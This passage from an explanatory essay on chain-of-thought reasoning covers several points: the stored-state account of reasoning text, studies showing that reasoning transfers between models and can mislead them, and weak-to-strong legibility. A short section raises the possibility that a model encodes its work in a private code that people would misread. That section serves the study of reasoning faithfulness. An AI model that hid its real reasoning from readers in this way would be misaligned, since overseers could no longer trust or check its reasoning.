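A step with no measured effect can still be necessary. If the model would have written an equivalent step anyway, adding it does not change the chance of reaching the answer. Adding the link between Corliss Archer and Temple could likewise have no measured effect if a model would always make that link itself.

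### Reasoning as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer an account of why such text can help a model without explaining its answer to people. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If $S_k$ is the text so far and $M$ is the model, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the new token to the end. The model starts afresh at each step, and everything it carries forward has to be recoverable from the text. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and may add only one word each time. That person would write down whatever helps the next round, and an onlooker could easily misread it.

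A model's intermediate text may leave out most of the work. For example, a program can calculate each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from the earlier ones, but the list it writes does not show the rule. The model may also use the text differently from how a person would read it. If the program added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 when it read them back, it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well.

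This shows what is possible but not what language models usually do. Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on human language leads models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. If each model used a private code, its reasoning should be of little use to other models or people.

### Reasoning that other readers can use

There is good evidence that reasoning carries over between models. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, took one model's reasoning on 100 medical calculations, removed any stated answer, and gave it to other models in place of their own. Agreement between the models rose from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent. The 7-billion-parameter OpenThinker got 24 percent of the calculations right with its own reasoning and 44 percent with that of GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger model.

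Bad reasoning also transfers between models. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 43 to 24 percent when it received the reasoning of a much weaker model, and some of the increased agreement was on the same wrong answers. The sentences that the 2019 evidence agents chose for one model also swayed other models. A text can therefore lead many readers to the same answer even when that answer is wrong.

Pal and colleagues also found some agreement between models and people. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated reasoning from four sources. The sources that made models agree more also got higher ratings, including for confidence in having understood the reasoning. This is the best evidence here that human confidence rises with usefulness to models, but it comes from only four sources, and the raters did not have to do the calculations. At least three of the five models are also from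 the Qwen family, so they may have tendencies in common that people don't share.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied 84,000 traces from 12 models. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long opening portions of a trace and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39), although 12 models is a small sample. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness.

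Short reasoning was often less useful, so keeping reasoning brief can conflict with including enough for other readers. Readability for people may be separate from both. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ranked third for helping weaker models, yet people in Bhambri and colleagues' study found it the hardest to follow. The tasks differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Quoted sentences and generated reasoning

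Most of these problems are smaller for selected evidence. People wrote the Wikipedia sentences for other people, so the words can't have acquired a private meaning during the model's training. A selector could still signal an answer through its choice of sentences, but it has far fewer ways to do so than a model that writes hundreds of steps in its own words.

A reader can also look up a quotation in its source. The sentence about Temple's posts is in her article whether or not the model understood it, whereas the claim that the Harlem Renaissance took place in the 1600s appears only in the model's reasoning. This check shows whether the quotation is genuine, but not what the selector left out.

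Selected evidence and written reasoning also limit the model differently. Chen and colleagues' reader model received only the selected sentences, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning usually still has all the source text and can return to it when a step is missing or wrong. Deleting a sentence from the selected evidence can therefore remove information that the reader model could then get only from its training, while deleting the same sentence from written reasoning may change nothing.
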